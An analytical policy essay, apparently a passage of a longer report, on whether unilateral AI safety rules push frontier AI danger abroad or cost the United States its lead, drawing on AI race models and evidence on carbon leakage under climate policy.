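The argument is also older than the dispute over AI safety. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* notes that Mark Zuckerberg used it in a congressional hearing on privacy, warning that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones in areas like facial recognition. In 2021 a trade association whose members included Google, Amazon and Apple used it against antitrust bills. Companies can make it against almost any rule, so it needs to be checked separately for each one.

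The strongest version of the objection goes further than any of these officials did. Suppose the United States makes its companies wait a year before training their next models. Chinese companies keep working and pick up some of the customers, investors and researchers that the American companies lose. They reach the same dangerous capabilities, perhaps a few months later than the Americans would have, with fewer safeguards and less outside scrutiny. The world is then in at least as much danger as before, and the country that was most worried about the danger has lost much of its power to do anything about it.

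### Moving the danger and losing the lead

That argument combines two claims. Displacement is the claim that a rule moves the danger abroad instead of reducing it. Forfeiture is the claim that the country with the rule loses power to countries without one. Johnson, Bessent and Trump all warned about forfeiture. They worried about America's position, and didn't argue that an American moratorium would make an AI catastrophe more likely.

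A person can believe that strict rules would forfeit a country's lead in AI without believing there is much danger to push abroad. Sacks, for example, thinks fears of AI harming people are overblown and told an interviewer they were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If he is right, a strict rule would make the United States lose its lead without preventing any harm.

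A country can also forfeit its lead while the total danger falls. If the United States stopped frontier development and China carried on exactly as planned, China would take the lead. But if each country had been running an independent 5% risk, as in the earlier example, the total danger would still nearly halve. Danger can also move abroad without the country forfeiting its lead. A testing law might lead an American company to train its next model in an allied country that has no such law. The danger would be about the same, but the company and its models would still be American.

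| | Danger falls | Danger moves abroad |
|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps its lead** | Americans test each model for a month, and China carries on as before | An American company trains its models in an allied country |
| **Country loses its lead** | Americans stop, and China carries on as before | Americans stop, and Chinese companies hire their researchers and win their customers |

Displacement reduces what a country gains from a rule, while forfeiture adds to what it loses. Suppose a rule is worth 100 to the world, and the country that adopts it gains 25 of that and loses 10. If displacement cancels 40% of the benefit, the country gains 15 and still loses 10. If there is no displacement but the country forfeits power that it values at 10, it gains 25 and loses 20. The rule is worthwhile in both cases. But if both happen, the country gains 15 and loses 20, so it does better without the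 rule. An opponent of a rule may therefore need the claims about displacement and forfeiture both to be true.

Displaced danger threatens everybody, but forfeited power mostly passes from the United States to China. Other countries will care about that shift to the extent that they prefer one country to the other.

### What displacement requires

Displacement makes a rule useless only if four things are true:

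1. The rule reduces frontier development at home.
2. Frontier development abroad rises because of the rule, or carries on until it reaches the same dangerous point.
3. The work abroad is at least as dangerous as the work it replaces.
4. Nothing else about the rule makes up for the added danger abroad.

Many rules, including SB 53, restrict frontier development so little that hardly any of it would move abroad. Johnson told reporters that AI needs independent auditors and transparency from developers, according to Reuters, but he also said that companies can regulate themselves, so he may not want such measures to be binding. He was objecting to a moratorium, where the leakage objection is strongest.

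The objection assumes that the rule causes foreign development to rise, a premise that is easy to overlook. If China was going to build a dangerous model anyway, that limits what an American rule can achieve, but the rule hasn't moved the danger to China. The leakage rate counts only foreign development that wouldn't have happened without the rule.

The relative hazard could be above or below one. An American company that moved its training abroad would take its staff and safety practices along, so the danger would stay about the same. A rival that is months behind would build less capable models than the leader gave up, and these would probably be less dangerous for now. But a government may run its projects in secret, and some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that China already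 leads in open-weight models. If a rule shifted development towards these models, which nobody can recall, the relative hazard might be well above one.

A rule may also lower the danger from abroad. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that SB 53 obliges large developers to report how they protect the weights of unreleased models. Better protection guards against theft by Chinese spies as well as against a dangerous model escaping. Supporters of safety rules also want location tags on advanced chips, which would make smuggling harder. The post adds that American rules might strengthen people in China who want safety rules of their own, and that a small rule now might prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules. Some of this is speculative, and reporting on security is easier than achieving it. But protecting the weights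 makes sense even to someone who cares only about beating China.

### How the work could move abroad

Companies can relocate. A company can avoid a limit on training runs on American soil by renting computing power abroad, and it can avoid a limit on American companies by moving its headquarters. It gains much less from moving if the rule covers everyone who sells in the United States.

Customers and investors can switch to foreign developers even if no company moves abroad. If a rule delays the next American model by six months, a German bank might buy a Chinese one instead, and its payments would help fund the next Chinese model. If the rule only requires a report, the bank has no reason to switch.

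Researchers who want to work on the most advanced models may leave for a country that still allows it. Even a few departures could matter, because the researchers would take unpublished knowledge with them. They might also take safety expertise, which could make their new employer more careful as well as more capable.

A national rule could make chips cheaper for developers abroad. Suppose a rule leads American companies to buy 100,000 fewer advanced chips, and the resulting drop in price leads foreign developers to buy 30,000 more. The leakage rate through this channel is then 30%. It would be lower if chip makers cut production in response to weaker demand, and export controls can stop particular countries from buying the chips at any price.

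Finally, rivals may change their pace when the leader slows down. A company might work harder because it now has a chance of winning, relax if it had been racing mainly out of fear of the leader, or slow down because it has less to copy. Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, reports Bessent telling Congress that Chinese companies distill closed American models, training their own models on the American models' outputs. If Bessent is right, a delay in releasing American models would also delay some Chinese progress, which would be negative leakage.

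China is unlikely to relax just because American executives call for caution. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who predicts that no company will really slow down and says they all want their competitors to. Chinese officials might find a binding law with outside inspectors harder to dismiss, since they could see that American companies were giving something up.

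### How much leakage would cancel the benefit

When the risks are small, simple arithmetic shows whether a rule still lowers the total danger. Suppose a rule reduces frontier development at home by 10 units and the leakage rate is 30%, so development abroad rises by 3 units. If each foreign unit is twice as dangerous as a domestic one, those 3 units add as much danger as 6 domestic units. The rule still lowers the total danger by the equivalent of 4 domestic units, which is 40% of its benefit without leakage.

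In general, the share that remains is 1 − (leakage rate × relative hazard). The rule lowers total danger if

leakage rate × relative hazard < 1.

The table uses invented figures to show how the share changes. A negative number means that the rule makes the world more dangerous.

| Leakage rate | Foreign work equally dangerous | Twice as dangerous | Four times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 80% | 60% |
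| 30% | 70% | 40% | −20% |
| 60% | 40% | −20% | −140% |

A rule can therefore fail to help even if leakage is below 100%. But for the objection to hold, either the leakage rate must be high or foreign development must be much more dangerous than domestic development. If the leakage rate is 10%, foreign development has to be at least ten times as dangerous before the rule does no good.

This test counts only the benefit of doing less at home. A rule can also make the same amount of development safer, for example by catching a dangerous model before its developer releases it. If a country's companies train as much as before, the country still gets that benefit, and foreign companies have little reason to train more.

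Suppose two countries each run an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, and one of them cuts its risk to 2%. The total risk falls from 9.75% to 6.9%. To bring it back to 9.75%, the other country's risk would have to rise to about 7.9% in response to the first country's rule, an increase of nearly 60%, because 0.98 × 0.921 ≈ 0.9025, the original chance of avoiding a catastrophe. These figures are only an illustration, but anyone who thinks a rule achieves nothing should be able to explain what would cause so large an increase.

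### When the danger lies at a single point

So far we have assumed that every unit of development adds a little danger. Suppose instead that AI becomes dangerous at one particular level of capability, and that the first country to reach it puts the whole world at risk. A rival country can then limit the benefit of a national rule without speeding up, just by continuing to develop AI.

Suppose the leading country is m months ahead of its rival and delays its own development by d months. If the rival doesn't change its plans, somebody still crosses the danger point, but later by min(d, m) months, the smaller of the delay and the lead. With a lead of 8 months, a 12-month delay postpones the crossing by 8 months. The other 4 months of delay don't postpone it any further, because the rival has already crossed.

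The next table also shows what happens if the rival changes pace. Month 0 is when the leader would have crossed without a rule.

| Delay and rival's response | Leader crosses | Rival crosses | Danger postponed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Month 0 | Month 8 | – |
| 6 months, rival unaffected | Month 6 | Month 8 | 6 months |
| 12 months, rival unaffected | Month 12 | Month 8 | 8 months |
| 12 months, rival gains 3 months | Month 12 | Month 5 | 5 months |
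| 12 months, rival loses 4 months | Month 12 | Month 12 | 12 months |

The delay would achieve nothing only if it caused the rival to make up the entire 8-month lead. But if the leader had no lead to begin with, its delay alone would postpone nothing. The size of the lead matters much more on this test than it does when every developer adds its own small risk.

A unilateral delay may work best when it is slightly shorter than the country's lead, because the technology's arrival is then postponed by the full delay and the country still gets there first. Amodei proposed something close to this in a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview, when he accepted the worry about China but suggested spending six months of a two-year lead on safety. If the lead is six to nine months, as Sacks estimates, the same delay could use up all of it.

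Postponing a danger helps only if people use the time to reduce it. Amodei now thinks they would. He argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from models that weak, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models far better subjects. If he is right, a month of delay is more useful now than it was in 2023.

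Crossing first matters less if both countries will cross eventually. Suppose an American crossing has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and a Chinese one 30%, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 44%, whoever goes first. The order does matter if the first country can prevent the second crossing or make it safer, which is how a safe leader could hope to protect everyone.

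### What race models predict about a rival

The best-known model of an AI race is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from its capability. The team with the most remaining capability wins, and its safety level is the chance that the world avoids disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins safely, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

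If two teams know each other's strength, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chose a higher level, the follower would prefer to take extra risks and win. With a lead of 0.4 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 40% and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 90%. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, writing about competition with China, similarly warns that a neck-and-neck race would erode safety standards.

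The model gives the following results for a rule that binds only the leader, assuming a lead of 0.4 and full enmity.

| Safety required of the leader | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No rule (leader chooses 40%) | Leader | 60% |
| 60% | Follower, with just under 20% safety | About 80% |
| 80% | Follower, with just under 40% safety | About 60% |
| 100% | Follower, with just under 60% safety | About 40% |

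The leader loses the race under all three rules, but only the mildest one makes the world more dangerous. The follower takes no more risk than it needs to win, so the more the rule holds the leader back, the more careful the follower can be. But a strict rule can also make the world more dangerous. With half as much enmity, the leader would choose 80% safety without a rule, and requiring 100% would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to about 40%.

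In these examples the leader already uses its whole lead for safety, so any stricter rule is bound to make it lose the race. Real American companies also have to race each other. Suppose two equally capable American companies are 0.4 ahead of a Chinese one. Each cuts its precautions to beat the other, until neither takes any and disaster is certain. If a rule requires both to have just under 40% safety, the chance of disaster falls to just over 60%, and the Chinese company still can't win. So a national rule can let companies use the country's lead for safety when none of them could do so alone without falling behind the others. Amodei seems to have something like this in mind when he writes that coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead.

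Other models imply that a rival wouldn't respond at all. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma, and in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, each player races whatever the others do. These models are pessimistic about restraint, but they also count against the claim that rules cause leakage, because if China will race at full speed whatever America does, an American rule can't cause it to race.

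China would respond differently if it preferred restraint as long as America held back too. If racing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 4 in that prisoner's dilemma, a country would hold back when its rival did, because joint restraint is worth 3. An American rule could then reduce Chinese development, if China believed the rule would last. We can't determine from a model which of these games China is playing, because that depends on what its leaders want and what they believe about the United States.

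John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that restrictions in a single country will have great difficulty holding until China, the United States and the leading companies negotiate together. Johnson's and Trump's remarks support him, since governments under pressure to compete may well repeal their own rules. But repeal is a different problem from displacement, because a repealed rule stops doing good but hasn't necessarily moved any danger abroad.

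### Does a catastrophe rule cost a country its lead?

Astral Codex Ten gives the most detailed reply to the forfeiture claim. The post estimates that the United States had ten times as much computing power for AI as China in 2025, which it equates with a lead of one to two years. It assumes a company would spend $25 million testing a model for catastrophic abilities, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion training GPT-6, so testing would add about a thousandth to the cost. People at AI companies consulted for the post said that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1%. Likely future demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1%.

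An American model that would have been 10 times as large as China's best would then be about 9.8 times as large. If every tenfold advantage in computing power adds one to two years to the lead, a 2% increase in cost would shorten the lead by roughly three to six days, and a 10% increase would shorten it by two to four weeks.

The cost of training GPT-6 was a forecast, and if the true figure was a tenth of the lower estimate, testing alone would come to 1% of it, which is still small. A fixed waiting period is a bigger problem because money can't shorten it. Three months would use up a third to a half of the lead that Sacks describes. If the rule imposed a new three-month wait every year and the rival never slowed down, even a nine-month lead would be gone after three years. Forfeiture is therefore an implausible objection to SB 53 but a serious one to a long unilateral pause.

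The post makes an exception for other kinds of AI rules. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as the blog describes it, requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess every year whether it discriminates. Such rules could discourage ordinary organisations from using AI, and according to the blog, China is likely to compete mainly on use. Catastrophe rules usually apply to a few very large developers instead. ITIF's complaints about European competition and privacy law may therefore have merit but little bearing on catastrophe rules.

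Regulation can even help an industry. Navigating AI Risks cites a 1974 American law that limited cardholders' liability for credit card fraud. People trusted cards more, and payment companies, which now bore the losses, developed some of the first commercial neural networks to detect fraud. Customers may well prefer AI models that outsiders have checked, though this example doesn't show that AI testing would have the same effect.

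Some opponents of a mandatory slowdown don't apply the forfeiture argument to a voluntary one. Johnson said that companies should slow down if they want to. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead, but without an antitrust exemption or a government approval process. If all the leading American companies slowed down by six months, the country would lose the same amount of time to China whether or not a law required it. Companies could reverse a voluntary slowdown more quickly, which is an advantage. But Sacks seems mainly concerned with government control and the power of large companies, which is an argument about how to slow down.

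The forfeiture claim also depends on what a lead is worth. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, engineers and alliances also matter. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. This is a good reply to Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. More powerful technology makes a lead worth more to a country that controls it, but also makes it worse to build the technology carelessly.

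A country can try to lengthen its lead while using part of it to improve safety. Anthropic thinks that stopping Chinese companies from evading chip controls and distilling American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would leave room for a six-month delay. The country can also try to get its rival to accept similar limits, so that a delay reduces its lead by less or not at all. Bessent himself has started to do some of this. In November 2026 he announced a dialogue with China in which the two countries would share testing methods and alert each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods and alerts wouldn't slow either country down, but both governments would need something like them before they could trust each other to slow down.

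## What leakage has measured elsewhere: carbon and polluting industry

Nobody has measured how much frontier AI development moves abroad when one country restricts it. Economists have asked the same question about carbon dioxide emissions since the early 1990s, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. If a steelworks moves from Belgium to a country with no carbon tax and pollutes as much as before, the move does nothing to reduce global emissions.

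Opponents of climate rules have made much the same argument as opponents of AI rules. As Aichele and Felbermayr recount in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2011), the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, arguing that the lack of binding targets for China and India would put it at an unfair competitive disadvantage.

### How economists define carbon leakage

The carbon leakage rate is calculated like the leakage rate for AI, but with emissions in place of frontier development. It is the increase in emissions abroad that a policy causes, divided by the decrease at home. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, measure both changes against what emissions would have been without the policy.

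The carbon leakage rate depends on how much activity moves and how much it emits in its new location. Suppose European mills make 100 tons less steel and Asian mills make 50 tons more. If the Asian mills emit twice as much per ton, the carbon leakage rate is 100%, even though only half the production moved. For AI, the equivalent figure is the share of activity that moves abroad multiplied by how hazardous it is there relative to at home.

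*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies and describes several channels of leakage. The most familiar is lost competitiveness. A carbon price makes European steel more expensive, so customers buy foreign steel, and over time companies build new plants abroad. Fuel prices are another channel. If Europe burns less coal, the world price falls and other countries burn more, even if no factory moves. The spread of clean technology works in the opposite direction, because a better electric furnace developed for the European market can also replace coal furnaces elsewhere. Changes in income can push foreign emissions up or down. Leakage can also happen within a country, when a rule covers large plants and smaller ones take over their business.

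### What economic models predict

Most forecasts of carbon leakage come from computer models of the world economy, in which researchers add a carbon price in some countries and calculate how the others respond. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Rutherford and Balistreri, 2012) compares several such models for the Energy Modeling Forum, which has different teams run the same scenarios on the same data. In a scenario where a group of developed countries acted alone to lower global emissions by 10%, leakage ranged from 5% to 19% across the models, with a mean of 12%.

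Branger and Quirion collected 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 studies and found a typical range of 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. The estimates are not fully independent. More than half the studies appeared in one special issue of a journal, and Branger and Quirion warn that modellers can adjust their settings after comparing their results with others'. The forecasts in Chen and colleagues' newer review range from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%, perhaps because many of the studies model only the energy sector.

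Leakage falls as more countries take part. Chen and colleagues estimate that the predicted leakage rate drops by almost 5 percentage points for each additional 10% of world emissions under a carbon price. In one study they reviewed, leakage through lost competitiveness would drop from 28% to 3% if China joined Europe's effort.

The best-known outlier is Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, with rates as high as 130%. At that rate, climate rules in rich countries would increase the world's emissions. According to the IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate science, the high figures come mainly from three assumptions:

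1. Average costs fall as a company produces more. Suppose a European and a foreign steelmaker each have fixed costs of 100 and sell 10 units, so the fixed cost per unit is 10. If a carbon tax drives half the European company's customers to its rival, its fixed cost per unit rises to 20 while the rival's falls to about 7, and it then loses even more customers.
2. A few large companies dominate the industry, and each plans around what the others will do.
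3. Customers see no difference between steel from different countries, so even a small difference in price makes them switch.

The IPCC thought such high rates were unlikely in practice. The heavy industries that could move produced only 15% to 20% of rich countries' carbon dioxide, while power stations and homes mostly cannot move. Governments also tended to exempt or protect the industries most likely to leave, and transport costs favoured local producers.

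### What happened once the policies took effect

Aichele and Felbermayr studied the carbon embodied in trade among 40 countries from 1995 to 2007, which includes emissions from making both the goods and their inputs. Their method allowed for the possibility that countries with Kyoto targets already differed from the rest. A country with a target imported about 8% more carbon from countries without one than it otherwise would have, and these imports were about 3% more carbon-intensive. They found robust evidence of leakage in at least five of 12 industries, including basic metals and paper but not textiles.

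The 8% is a share of imports, not of the cut at home, so it is not a leakage rate. In a later presentation, Felbermayr (2018) reported that Kyoto reduced countries' domestic emissions but not their carbon footprints, which count the emissions from everything a country consumes. If footprints did not fall, trade cancelled the gain. But a fall may have gone undetected, and most other evidence points to much less leakage.

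The EU's emissions trading system caps emissions from power stations and heavy industry and requires companies to hold an allowance for each ton they emit. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked for effects on trade, measured in both money and embodied carbon, and found no evidence of leakage. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, studied companies that already operated outside Europe and could move production there fairly easily, and also found no significant shift.

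Chen and colleagues pooled the more reliable studies of trading systems in Europe, the United States, China and Japan.

| What might move | Studies pooled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | No clear effect |
| Emissions within a company | 4 | No clear effect overall, though some in China |
| Electricity between American states | 4 | No clear effect overall, but slightly more coal power outside the regulated states |
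| New investment | 4 | A clear shift away from regulated places |

The result for investment is the most worrying. A company with a working furnace in Germany will probably keep using it but may build its next one elsewhere, and that decision may not show up in trade statistics for years. Under China's regional trial schemes, companies shifted investment within about three years, even though the average carbon price was only $5 a ton.

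Recent estimates of the leakage rate are moderate. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, studied manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020 and found a median rate of about 3% and a mean of 14%. The mean is higher because leakage is severe in a minority of cases, especially in small open economies and in industries like basic metals. Another OECD working paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, uses data on individual plants in 140 countries and roughly estimates that leakage through trade cancelled about 13% of the reduction in emissions from cement and steel.

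### Why the findings differ

Leakage in Europe has been low partly because governments softened the policy by giving companies free allowances. If an allowance costs €50, a steelworks that emits 100,000 tons a year would have to pay €5 million, but with 90,000 free allowances it would pay only €500,000. It would still save €50 for every ton it avoids, but it would have much less reason to move abroad.

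By giving free allowances to industries that might have left, Europe seems to have avoided some leakage but also weakened the policy. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, reports that industrial emissions fell by less than 9% between 2013 and 2022, compared with nearly 30% in the energy sector, which faced stricter rules.

Carbon prices were also low for most of the period. The Umweltbundesamt (2026), Germany's environment agency, thinks low prices and protective measures can explain why researchers found so little leakage, and notes that some recent studies find a greater risk at higher prices. The evidence on prices is mixed. Chen and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's carbon price and the leakage it predicted, and China's schemes moved investment even at a very low carbon price.

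Models and measurements also cover different things. A study of trade in steel can't detect the extra coal that other countries burn when the world coal price falls. Models can include this effect, but many assume that capital doesn't move between countries, so they leave out the shift in investment that appears in the data.

Forecasts and measurements agree most closely for electricity. A utility in a regulated American state can buy power from a plant in the next state over existing lines, so production can move without new construction. Chen and colleagues cite one model that estimates leakage from California's scheme at 45%. Leakage seems to be higher when customers can switch suppliers quickly and transport is cheap.

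### How leakage can be negative

A rule at home can also reduce emissions abroad. Baylis, Fullerton and Karney (2014), in *Negative Leakage*, describe one way this could happen without any new technology. A carbon tax leads companies to replace some fuel with labour and equipment. If they draw these from companies that don't pay the tax, those companies produce and emit less.

For example, two industries might employ 500 engineers each. If a tax on one leads it to hire 50 of the other's engineers to install cleaner equipment, the untaxed industry's output and emissions might fall by about a tenth. This happens only if engineers can move between the two industries and few customers switch to the untaxed one. The amount of leakage also depends on fuel producers. If they keep selling as much oil as before, the price falls until buyers burn all of it.

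Companies may also extend good practice to places where no rule requires it. In one study that Chen and colleagues reviewed, companies covered by the trading systems in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama cut emissions even at facilities the systems didn't cover. The choice of policy matters too. Hemmerlé and colleagues found that support for clean technology tended to make a country's imports less carbon-intensive, whereas carbon taxes and trading systems made them more carbon-intensive.

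### Pollution havens and Europe's border charge

Aichele and Felbermayr describe carbon leakage as a special case of the pollution haven effect, the influence of environmental rules on trade and on where companies produce. A pollution haven is a country that attracts dirty industry because its rules are lax. Research on other kinds of pollution has found that environmental rules affect companies' choices but are rarely the main consideration. According to DIW Berlin's *Europe's Mechanism for Countering the Risk of Carbon Leakage*, companies relocate mainly for cheaper energy, closer customers, better infrastructure and skilled workers.

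The EU is replacing free allowances with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. The charge has applied to steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen since January 1, 2026, according to PRI, a network of investors. Importers must buy certificates for the carbon emitted in making these goods. In the first quarter, a certificate cost €75.36 per ton of carbon dioxide, according to Metalnomist's *CBAM Certificate Price Starts Reshaping EU Import Costs Across Fertiliser and Steel* (2026). At that price, the full charge on a ton of steel whose production emitted two tons of carbon dioxide would be about €150. Importers pay less for now because the EU is phasing in the charge until 2034.

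Models predict that border charges will reduce leakage but not end it, partly because the charges can't stop people in other countries from heating their homes with cheaper coal. In Böhringer and colleagues' comparison, a border charge lowered the mean leakage rate from 12% to 8%. In Branger and Quirion's collection, the mean fell from 14% to 6%.

A border charge also makes other countries bear more of the cost. In Böhringer and colleagues' scenario, the countries that cut emissions lost three times as much output as the rest without a charge, but about as much as the rest with one. *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* (Das, 2026) reports that small Indian exporters face new compliance costs and weaker European demand. Böhringer and colleagues think a border charge might persuade other countries to join in, but could also start a trade conflict.

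It is too early to know whether the European charge is reducing leakage. EU steel imports fell 5% in the first half of 2026, according to EUROMETAL's *EUROFER* (2026), but Argus Media points out that tighter import quotas were also coming in. Imports fell 10% in the first quarter and only 2% in the second, possibly because importers had stocked up before the charge began. Metalnomist reports heavy buying in 2025, but analysts at S&P Global found no strong evidence of this in shipping data. Even a lasting fall in imports wouldn't prove that global emissions had fallen, because foreign mills could sell the same steel elsewhere.

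The charge also leaves a gap if it covers imported steel but not the steel inside an imported machine, because a European manufacturer can then avoid the carbon price by making the machine abroad. EU lawmakers reached a provisional deal to strengthen the charge in December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). The deal would extend the charge to 417 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium from January 2028, as Silva reports in *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause* (2026).

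### How far the comparison with AI holds

Carbon emissions add up, so 20% leakage leaves 80% of the benefit. The same is true of AI if each unit of frontier development adds its own small danger, but not if the danger begins at a threshold. Suppose a rule cancels ten large training runs at home and causes one more abroad. The leakage rate is 10%, but if that one run crosses the threshold, it could wipe out the whole benefit. Nine extra foreign runs far below the threshold would mean 90% leakage but add very little danger.

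Carbon leakage rates are averages over thousands of plants, so a single company's decision has little effect on them. So few companies build frontier models that one relocation could turn low leakage into high leakage. Babiker's assumptions also fit frontier AI better than they fit most of the economy, because training a model is expensive while serving another customer costs little, a few large developers watch each other closely, and many customers can switch models easily. AI developers also lack the protection from foreign competition that distance gives cement makers, since a model can reach customers anywhere over the internet.

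Leakage above 100% is therefore more plausible for a strict AI rule than one would expect from the usual climate figures. It is still far from certain, because a foreign developer would need enough chips and researchers to take over the work, whereas a foreign steelmaker may only need to run its existing furnaces longer.

A steelworks that moves abroad doesn't spread a new way to cause harm, because people in every country already know how to burn coal. But a few AI researchers who move could give another country a dangerous ability it didn't have before. No later rule can erase what people in a foreign laboratory have learned, whereas a later carbon tax can shrink a foreign steel industry.

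Copeland and Taylor's *Free trade and global warming* (2005) distinguishes three reasons a country might change its emissions when others change theirs: to free ride on their cuts, to respond to new prices, or to adjust to a change in its own income. None of these is rivalry. India, for example, isn't racing Europe to some level of emissions when it makes steel. China's response to an American AI rule would depend partly on the race between the two countries, and we can't predict the direction of that response from carbon data.

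The warning about free allowances applies well to AI rules. Low leakage under a mild rule is weak evidence that leakage would be low under a strict one, so Europe's experience with carbon is a better guide to SB 53 than to a long unilateral pause.

A government worried about AI leakage should track where companies plan to build data centres as well as where they sell models, because investment may move first. It should also decide which loss it wants to prevent. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* recommends distinguishing leakage of carbon from leakage of production or investment, because confusing them can lead governments to weaken a policy unnecessarily. A steel town can lose jobs to a cleaner foreign mill even though the move benefits the climate. Similarly, a country could lose AI investment without the danger moving abroad.

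In models of carbon leakage, leakage falls as more countries join an agreement, and this may matter even more for AI. A climate agreement needs dozens of countries to cover nearly all emissions, but rules binding developers in just the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier AI development.

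## Whether frontier development would move or be replaced

A carbon tax can raise emissions abroad because a steelmaker moves its furnace or because a foreign steelmaker wins its customers. Similarly, under AI rules, a company might move its frontier development to another country, or a foreign company might replace it by building the models it gave up. These two possibilities need separate evidence, because a Chinese company could overtake OpenAI even if OpenAI were unable to leave the United States.

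### What keeps frontier work in one place

The largest AI data centre in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It has the computing power of more than a million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Cottier and Bye's (2026) comparison for the research group Epoch AI, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. A company could ship its chips abroad, but it would first need a building, cooling equipment and an enormous supply of power there.

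But a company can use a data centre without owning one. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Chinese developers rented American chips in data centres outside China until the US Commerce Department closed that loophole in November 2026. A researcher in Shanghai could train a model remotely in Southeast Asia. An American company could do the same if a rule covered only training in the United States.

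The Gulf states weaken these ties further because they have cheap energy and a lot of money to invest. In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. But the cluster depends on American chips, which need an American export licence. A developer could therefore move to the Gulf to avoid California's rules, but this would be a much less reliable way to avoid rules that the US government was determined to enforce.

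Staff are easier to move than data centres. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. Many of them have already changed countries for work. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that Chinese researchers come for higher salaries, more computing power and talented colleagues. A reporting duty would take away none of these, but a ban on training large models would take away the computing power, and these researchers might then leave for countries that still offered it.

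Existing investment also keeps companies in place, at least for a while. Graylin and Rosenwasser put spending on AI infrastructure by the largest cloud companies at roughly $725 billion in 2026. The buildings already paid for will stay where they are, but companies could build the next ones anywhere, and the clearest movement under carbon rules was also in new investment. Customers do less to keep a company in a country, since it can serve them from abroad. But a company would also gain little by leaving if the rule covers every model sold in that country, wherever it was developed.

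### What companies threatened and what they did

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI has since opened several European offices. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of California's SB 53, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so this prediction was never tested.

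California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco. This is weak evidence that regulation doesn't drive developers away, because the law requires so little of them. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so companies have not yet had any obligations under it to escape.

Companies have more often withheld products. In 2024 Meta said it wouldn't release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because it found European regulators unpredictable. Apple kept its new AI features off European iPhones for several months, blaming the EU's competition rules. In both cases Europeans lost out on a product that the company kept developing in the United States, but no frontier development moved, and the danger to the world didn't change much. The main obstacles were privacy and competition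 law, so these cases are weak evidence of how companies respond to rules meant to prevent catastrophes.

In the clearest recent case, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around their safeguards against cyberattacks. Graylin and Rosenwasser explain that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The models were offline for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

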